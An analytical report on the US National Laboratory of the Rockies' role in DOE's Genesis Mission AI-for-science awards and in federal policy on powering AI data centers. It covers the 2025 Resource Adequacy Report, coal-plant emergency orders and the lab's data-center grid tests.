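Steven Spurgeon led NLR's part of a team on manufacturing energy materials. Many materials succeed in a laboratory but fail commercially because they are too expensive or difficult to make in quantity. The team wanted AI to take account of cost, scale and supply chains while researchers were still choosing what to develop. Training a model to do this requires records of what happens when production grows, and these are scarce. NLR planned to generate them in a new building for processing energy materials at scale, which will not be complete until 2027.

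Ryan King led NLR's work on the critical minerals team, which covered everything from finding an ore to processing it. NLR concentrated on controlling the machines that crush, grind and separate the ore. As high-grade deposits run out, the material entering a plant varies more, so settings that suit one batch may waste ore from the next. NLR contributed models designed for control and hoped to add its more detailed physics simulations later.

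By July 2026, NLR stated on its website that it had "previously" participated in the model teams, but did not explain whether the teams had ended, merged or changed form. Competitive awards may have replaced them. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists an award for MOAT-Core, apparently the successor to MOAT, a particle-accelerator team from the Mission's early months.

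The closest equivalent for the grid is a three-year, $14.2 million project to develop a grid foundation model. Brookhaven Lab leads it, and NLR is one of more than 20 collaborators. An NREL researcher had already contributed to *Foundation Models for the Electric Power Grid* (2024), which proposed such models. But Brookhaven does not describe the project as a continuation of GridAI, and the project's main purpose is to plan for new electricity demand.

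The project aims to simulate a billion scenarios in 24 hours. At that rate, checking all the pairs of failures in the earlier example would take 72 minutes, but checking the sets of three would still take more than five months.

### The July 2026 awards

DOE selected 278 projects on 22 July 2026. It had received more than 5,000 applications, according to UT Austin's *Department of Energy's New AI-for-Science 'Genesis Mission' Awards Funding*. Universities lead 168 of the projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organisations four. DOE had about $294 million available for the competition. It gave no total for the July awards, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects*, but Gil put DOE's contribution at more than $250 million, the American Institute of Physics reported.

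NLR takes part in 12 of the projects and leads four, while PNNL leads 16 and contributes to 26 others (PNNL, 2026). All of NLR's projects are Phase I awards, which last nine months and are worth $500,000 to $750,000 each, according to a Department of Energy question-and-answer document. The four that NLR leads are therefore worth $2 million to $3 million together, before it shares any funding with partners. That is about half of one percent of the lab's DOE funding for the year.

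The four projects NLR leads cover vibrations caused by flowing air or water, the movement of electric charge in semiconductors, weather models for predicting water supplies, and catalysts for fuel cells. The eight led by other institutions include work on mineral exploration, thin-film materials and sorghum that stays upright. Judging by the titles, only AURORA-AI is plainly about running a grid. In that project, the University of Alaska Fairbanks will use real-time AI to make Alaskan utilities more resilient. So the awards draw more on NLR's materials science and simulation than on the grid expertise prominent in its earlier AI work.

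The projects had not produced final results by December 2026, nor were they due to. Selected teams still had to negotiate with DOE, and even a project that started on the day of the announcement would run until April 2027. According to NJIT's *The Genesis Mission*, teams that want a larger Phase II award must apply by 17 December 2026. DOE estimated these awards at $6 million to $15 million over three years. It will have to choose among teams that have not finished the work meant to show which approaches deserve more money.

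### Disputes over goals and money

DOE wants the Mission to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. That requires growth of about 7 percent a year, but nobody can check progress without an agreed measure of productivity and a baseline. At a congressional hearing in December 2025, Gil proposed to judge progress by computing capacity, the size and quality of datasets, the models' problem-solving ability, and whether scientists adopt them. But computing and data are inputs to research, and scientists may adopt a tool that does not lead to more discoveries. IFP is right to urge Congress to require clearer goals before supporting the Mission.

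Gil also told the hearing that AI could be 100 to 10,000 times faster than traditional systems. Individual calculations may speed up by that much, but whole projects do not. If a simulation takes up a tenth of a project's time, making it instant would shorten the project by only 10 percent.

Critics have objected more often to the cuts made alongside the Mission than to the Mission itself. At the same hearing, Representative Deborah Ross, a Democrat, welcomed the Mission but warned that cancelled grants and dismissed scientists would undermine it. Asad Ramzanali, a White House science official under President Biden, argued that the Mission should not substitute for other federal research, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*. Zhang (2026) wrote in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that Gil has rejected reports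 that his office is diverting research funds to the Mission.

NLR's case supports the critics. For fiscal 2027, the administration requested $1.2 billion for DOE's AI and quantum office while proposing to cut NLR's funding by more than half. It also proposed closing the Atmospheric Radiation Measurement facility, according to AIP. That facility is NLR's partner in the weather project, one of the four awards the lab leads.

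In October 2026, 11 companies committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the Genesis Mission, including $1 billion from Nvidia, according to Wilkinson (2026) in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*. These credits can relieve a shortage of computing, but they do not pay for researchers' salaries or test equipment maintenance.

Wilkinson (2026) reports in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that Gil said in November that funding limited the Mission's scale. Both chambers of Congress had rejected the $1.2 billion request, and a Senate draft would allow about $468 million for Genesis work across three DOE offices. DOE is operating under a stopgap law that expires on 11 December 2026, six days before the Phase II applications are due. NLR's teams may have to apply without knowing how much DOE can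 spend.

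## Lab analysis and US policy on powering AI data centers

The laboratory contributed to a 2025 DOE report on grid reliability. DOE then cited the report when it ordered an old coal plant to stay open. This is the best-documented link between the lab's analysis and a federal decision about power for AI. There is no good evidence that the lab's work shaped DOE's much larger spending on transmission.

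### Who estimated the demand

In July 2024 the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board, a panel of outside experts, recommended that DOE and its laboratories rapidly assess how to supply data centers with power. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, not NREL, produced the estimate of demand that DOE came to rely on. Berkeley was already preparing it as a successor to earlier studies required by Congress, according to DOE's *Clean Energy Resources to Meet Data Center Electricity Demand*. NREL had a smaller role as one of three laboratories that advised state regulators on matters such as electricity prices for data centers.

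Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that data centers used 4.4 percent of US electricity in 2023 and would probably use 6.7 to 12 percent by 2028. NREL researchers took their national figures from Berkeley Lab, for example in *Considerations for Distributed Edge Data Centers and Use of Building Loads* (Garg, Booten and colleagues, 2025). According to the US Department of Energy's *Powering America's AI Future*, Berkeley Lab has since estimated a share of 11.8 percent for 2030, with scenarios from 9.5 to 15.3 percent. The highest scenario is about 60 percent above the lowest, which is a wide range for anyone deciding today whether to build a power plant.

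### What a shortfall is

Engineers call a grid "resource adequate" if it has enough generation to meet demand in every hour, within an accepted risk of falling short. Suppose a region has 100 GW of generation available on a hot evening and 95 GW of demand. If new data centers add 8 GW of demand, the region will be 3 GW short.

The region could build another 3 GW of power plants, or the data centers could cut their demand by 3 GW until the evening peak had passed. Doing this for 40 hours a year would cut their annual use by 120 GWh, less than 0.2 percent of what they would use at full power all year. But if the region also closed 5 GW of old plants, the gap would grow to 8 GW, and all the new data centers would have to switch off.

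### The July 2025 reliability report

President Trump signed executive order 14262, *Strengthening the Reliability and Security of the United States Electric Grid* (Federal Register, 2025), on 8 April 2025. It gave DOE 30 days to develop a uniform method for measuring each region's spare capacity and 90 days to publish the method with any results. Trump also chose a remedy before DOE did the analysis, directing the department to identify the plants most important to reliability and use its legal powers to keep them available.

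DOE published its *Resource Adequacy Report* on 7 July 2025. Its analysts divided the contiguous United States into 23 regions and simulated every hour of 2030 using weather from 12 different years. For each hour, they compared demand with the output of the power plants likely to be working in those conditions. A region that ran low could use batteries, import power from its neighbours and call on customers who had agreed to cut their use. If it still had too little power, the model recorded a shortfall.

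The results depend heavily on three assumptions. DOE assumed that new data centers would add 50 GW of demand by 2030, roughly the middle of a range of published estimates from 35 to 108 GW. It assumed that 104 GW of existing plants, mostly coal, would close, and that developers would add 209 GW of new capacity, including 124 GW of solar, 32 GW of wind, 31 GW of batteries and 20 GW of natural gas. DOE also ran the model with the same additions but no closures.

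| | Current grid | 2030 with closures | 2030 without closures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average hours with a shortfall per year | 8.1 | 817.7 | 269.9 |
| Hours in the worst weather year | 50 | 1,316 | 658 |
| Average share of demand not met | 0.0005% | 0.0465% | 0.0164% |

DOE's headline claim was that the risk of outages would rise a hundredfold, from 8.1 to 817.7 hours a year. This total includes every hour with a shortfall, however small. That is more than 9 percent of the year, but the missing energy is less than 0.05 percent of demand.

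The shortfalls were also concentrated in certain regions. PJM, the grid operator for much of the mid-Atlantic and for Virginia's many data centers, averaged 430 hours of shortfalls a year. Only New England and New York met DOE's standards in the scenario with closures, and DOE had assumed that neither would gain any new data centers.

More importantly, DOE writes in describing its method that the shortfalls represent "unrealizable AI and data center load growth", or data centers that could not connect because there was too little power for them. They do not mean that grid operators would let new demand cause blackouts. Failing to connect these data centers would hinder the administration's AI plans, but it is much less alarming than a hundredfold increase in outages.

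DOE calculated that 23 GW of perfectly reliable generation would bring every region up to its standard. That is less than half of the demand it expected from new data centers, which suggests that flexible data centers could close much of the gap. (DOE's text is inconsistent about whether the 23 GW allows for the plant closures.)

### What the lab contributed to it

DOE wrote that it had prepared the report "in collaboration with and with assistance from" PNNL and NREL. NREL's own account describes a larger role. In the slide presentation *Integrating Data Centers and Grid Technologies At Scale*, Baggu (2026) says the lab gave DOE's Office of Electricity the data and models needed "to simulate every generator and major transmission line" and made it possible for the administration to meet the 90-day deadline.

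DOE's published analysis treated each region as if all its power plants and customers were connected at a single point, and it limited only the flow of power between regions. The inputs that can be traced to NREL are modest. The lab provided synthetic weather data that the company Evolved Energy Research had created for one of the lab's models, and seven of the 12 weather years were synthetic. NREL also supplied the technical characteristics of wind and solar plants for those years, and DOE used the lab's map zones to match different datasets.

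Most of the central data came from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), including the planned closures, the new plants and the original model of how power moves between regions. In its fact sheet *The Department Of Energy's Resource Adequacy Report Affirms The Energy Emergency* (2025), the U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) likewise described its findings as based on similar work by NERC.

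Baggu also credits the lab with helping to identify essential plants, but DOE published results only for regions, so he may have been referring partly to unpublished work. The lab clearly helped, but only its own statements support the claim that DOE would have missed its deadline without it.

### Objections to the report

Critics objected most strongly to how DOE treated old and new power plants. DOE removed every plant whose owner had announced a closure, even if the owner had not begun the formal process. But it added only projects at an advanced stage, such as those with signed agreements to connect to the grid. DOE acknowledged in an appendix that this left "minimal capacity additions beyond 2026". The closure scenario therefore combined six years of closures with little more than two years of construction.

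Kent Chandler, a former chairman of Kentucky's utility regulator, told Utility Dive that the assumptions were "near-extreme". Caitlin Marquis of Advanced Energy United, a trade group, pointed out that DOE had left out an 800 MW nuclear plant in Michigan that was preparing to reopen. DOE's tables support her point, since they show no change in the region's nuclear capacity between 2024 and 2030. The omission is strange because DOE itself lent $1.52 billion to restart the plant.

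DOE's scenario without closures partly addresses this criticism by showing that data centers could cause shortfalls even if every old plant stayed open. But it uses the same short list of new plants, so it probably overstates the shortfalls too.

Another objection was that DOE overstated the reliability of gas plants. DOE acknowledged that its breakdown data do not include failures caused by fuel supply interruptions. Such failures matter in extreme cold, and Chandler cited Winter Storm Elliott in 2022 as an example. Correcting this would make the predicted shortages worse but also weaken the case for relying on gas plants to prevent them.

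Chandler also said that most studies of this kind compare several scenarios and rank their likelihood, according to the R Street Institute's *Clean Energy Groups Seek Rehearing on DOE Resource Adequacy Report*. DOE argued in the report that fixed assumptions based on past events are more transparent. That is a reasonable defence of using real weather, but it does not explain why DOE published results for only one level of data-center growth when estimates differed by a factor of three. DOE also could not easily tell how much data-center demand NERC's forecasts already included, so it may have counted some of it twice.

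In August 2025 three trade groups, the American Clean Power Association, Advanced Energy United and ACORE, formally asked DOE to reconsider its report. They argued in their *Request for Rehearing of the Clean Energy Organizations* (2025) that what DOE called a report was actually a rule, which they could challenge in court. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel, the state's consumer advocate, filed its own *Motion to Intervene and Request for Rehearing* (2025). Several state attorneys general, who feared that DOE would use the report to renew emergency orders for coal plants, also filed a request, according to the Washington Examiner's *States challenge federal report promoting coal plants*.

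### How DOE used it to keep a coal plant open

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act allows the energy secretary to order a power plant to run during an emergency. DOE first issued such an order for the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan in May 2025, days before the owner planned to close it. The reliability report did not yet exist, so it cannot have been the reason for the policy.

DOE did cite the report when it renewed the order in August (*Order No. 202-25-7*, 2025). It quoted a general warning that the nation's grid would be unable to meet demand from manufacturing and AI, but not the results for the Midwest, which were less helpful to its case. DOE's model found no shortfalls on the region's current grid, and none in 2030 if plants stayed open. With closures, it projected shortfalls in an average of 38 hours a year by 2030. This is a reason to be careful about closing plants over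 the next few years, but it is not evidence of an emergency in August 2025.

DOE would probably have renewed the order without its own report, and therefore without the lab's contribution, because it had more immediate evidence from other sources. The region's grid operator, the Midcontinent Independent System Operator, had relied on Campbell during a heatwave in June and had issued alerts on at least 40 of 69 summer days. Based on a survey, the operator and state regulators also predicted a shortage of 1.4 GW in 2027, rising to 8.2 GW in 2030.

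Michigan, Minnesota, Illinois and a group of environmental organisations objected to the renewal. In January 2026, DOE replied in its *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* (2026) that the law does not require a shortage to be imminent, and that waiting until a blackout was near would leave too little time to prevent it. It again cited the reliability report. The Niskanen Center (2025), a think tank, had told a federal appeals court in December 2025 that DOE's own evidence showed that the region's existing planning and markets could handle the problem.

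Electric Energy Online (2026) reported that DOE renewed the order again in May 2026 and repeated the hundredfold figure. By then DOE had stronger independent support for its longer-term concern, because NERC had judged the region at high risk of energy shortfalls over the next five years.

The Department of the Interior also cited the report in a 1 August 2025 order that called wind and solar an "inefficient" use of federal land, according to Utility Dive. This was awkward for NREL, which the government had founded to study solar energy. Grid Strategies, a consultancy, estimated that customers would pay $3.1 billion a year by 2028 if DOE stopped uneconomic fossil-fuel plants from retiring.

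### Speed to Power and transmission

Keeping old plants open does little to help a data center that cannot connect to the grid. In September 2025, DOE began Speed to Power, an initiative to build large generation and transmission projects faster. DOE first asked for suggestions of multi-gigawatt projects that could serve large data centers, according to RTO Insider's *Speed to Power*.

DOE later allocated $1.9 billion to a related programme called SPARK, which pays for upgrades to the transmission system. These include reconductoring, which means replacing the wires on an existing line with better ones. According to Baggu, this can double the power the line carries without a new route. The lab also promotes dynamic line rating, which uses sensors to detect cool or windy weather. A line's limit depends on how hot it gets, so it can safely carry more power in those conditions.

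The lab's expertise overlaps with SPARK, but DOE's summary of the programme does not mention the lab, and no public document shows that NREL's analysis shaped either SPARK or Speed to Power. DOE's budget cut most of the lab's money for transmission planning and permitting in fiscal 2026, which suggests that DOE was not depending on the lab for this work.

The lab's most visible product on where to build data centers was a national map published in 2025. It was made by Billy Roberts and shows data centers, major transmission lines, fiber-optic networks and population centers. *Powering Data* (O'Neil 2025) used it to illustrate an account of the lab's 2025 forum on powering data centers, which drew more than 300 participants. The map is useful for a first look at a region, but it does not show whether nearby power lines have spare capacity, which is what a developer most needs to know. NREL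 acknowledged in a fact sheet that the map represented only part of the data and analysis needed to choose a site.

Garg and colleagues proposed a more useful map for small data centers of up to 20 MW, which connect to local power lines. The map would show the spare capacity on each line and how much more capacity utilities could free up by making nearby buildings more efficient or shifting when they use electricity. For example, a building could cool its rooms before the evening peak. The lab funded the paper itself, and the map is a proposal rather than federal policy.

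### A private data center on the lab's land

In April 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright proposed that a private company build a data center and a power plant on the lab's Flatirons Campus, as part of a plan covering 16 DOE sites. The company would pay rent, give the lab some of its computing time, or both. The Colorado Sun reported that Wright wanted developers to build 110 units of power for every 100 they used, so that the grid would benefit. DOE aimed to have the first centers running by the end of 2027.

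The plan appears to have gone no further at Flatirons. In July 2025 DOE chose four sites to develop first, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina. It has since promoted a far larger project at its Portsmouth site in Ohio, where SoftBank and the utility AEP Ohio plan 10 GW of new generation.

### Testing data centers on a small grid

The lab's more distinctive work is on how data centers behave once connected. An AI data center's demand can rise or fall fivefold in less than a second, according to the National Laboratory of the Rockies' *How To Power a Data Center (Text Version)*. If an on-site generator supplies the data center, each jump in demand suddenly makes the generator harder to turn while the engine or turbine driving it continues to push. This twists the shaft between them, and repeated twisting wears the shaft out.

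In a demonstration funded by DOE's Office of Electricity and published in February 2026, researchers reproduced the problem on the lab's ARIES test platform. They used measurements from a large data services company to control a 7 MW machine that imitated a data center. They connected the machine to a generator of about 2.5 MW, a 1 MW battery and fuel cells.

Baggu's slides show how a camera made the strain visible. The shaft turned 30 times a second and the camera filmed it at 30 frames a second, so the shaft appeared still when it turned smoothly and appeared to move when its rotation was uneven.

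*Evaluating Mixed Energy Resources To Meet Dynamic Power Demand of Data Centers* (O'Neil, 2026) reports that the batteries and fuel cells could absorb the sudden swings while the generator supplied steady power. In Baggu's slides, the battery absorbed the swings in "grid-forming" mode, in which it helps set the grid's voltage and frequency instead of following them. When the researchers simulated a generator failure, the battery and fuel cells temporarily kept the system running. The battery stored 1 MWh, enough to supply 1 MW for about an hour.

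This is good evidence that the approach works on a small scale. But the lab's descriptions leave out how much the strain fell, how much longer the generator would last and what the extra equipment would cost. A company would need those figures to decide whether to buy a battery or replace its generator more often.

The lab has also tested whether data centers can help the grid by changing their demand. With Verrus, a data center developer, researchers simulated a 70 MW center and connected the simulation to a real controller. They wanted to know whether the center could support the grid without interrupting its computing or requiring expensive new utility equipment. In another project, the lab spent about six weeks in late 2025 testing a backup power system made by ON.energy, using machines that imitated an AI data center and grid disturbances.

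In May 2026 DOE opened Agora, a permanent facility for such experiments, at the lab. The Office of Electricity and industry partners fund it, and Verrus, Schneider Electric and Compass Datacenters are taking part, according to *U.S. Department of Energy Launches Data Center Grid Test-bed* (Oladimeji, 2026). Schneider Electric had already supported the lab's plan for a consortium on data-center power, announced at the 2025 forum.

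Agora could help show whether the 3 GW of flexible demand in the earlier example is realistic. The launch announcement included no measurements. The most useful measurements would show how much a data center can cut its power use, how quickly, and for how long before its customers notice. Agora's grid simulator can handle 2 MW, while a large data center may need 100 to 500 MW, so utilities will also want the results repeated at a working site.
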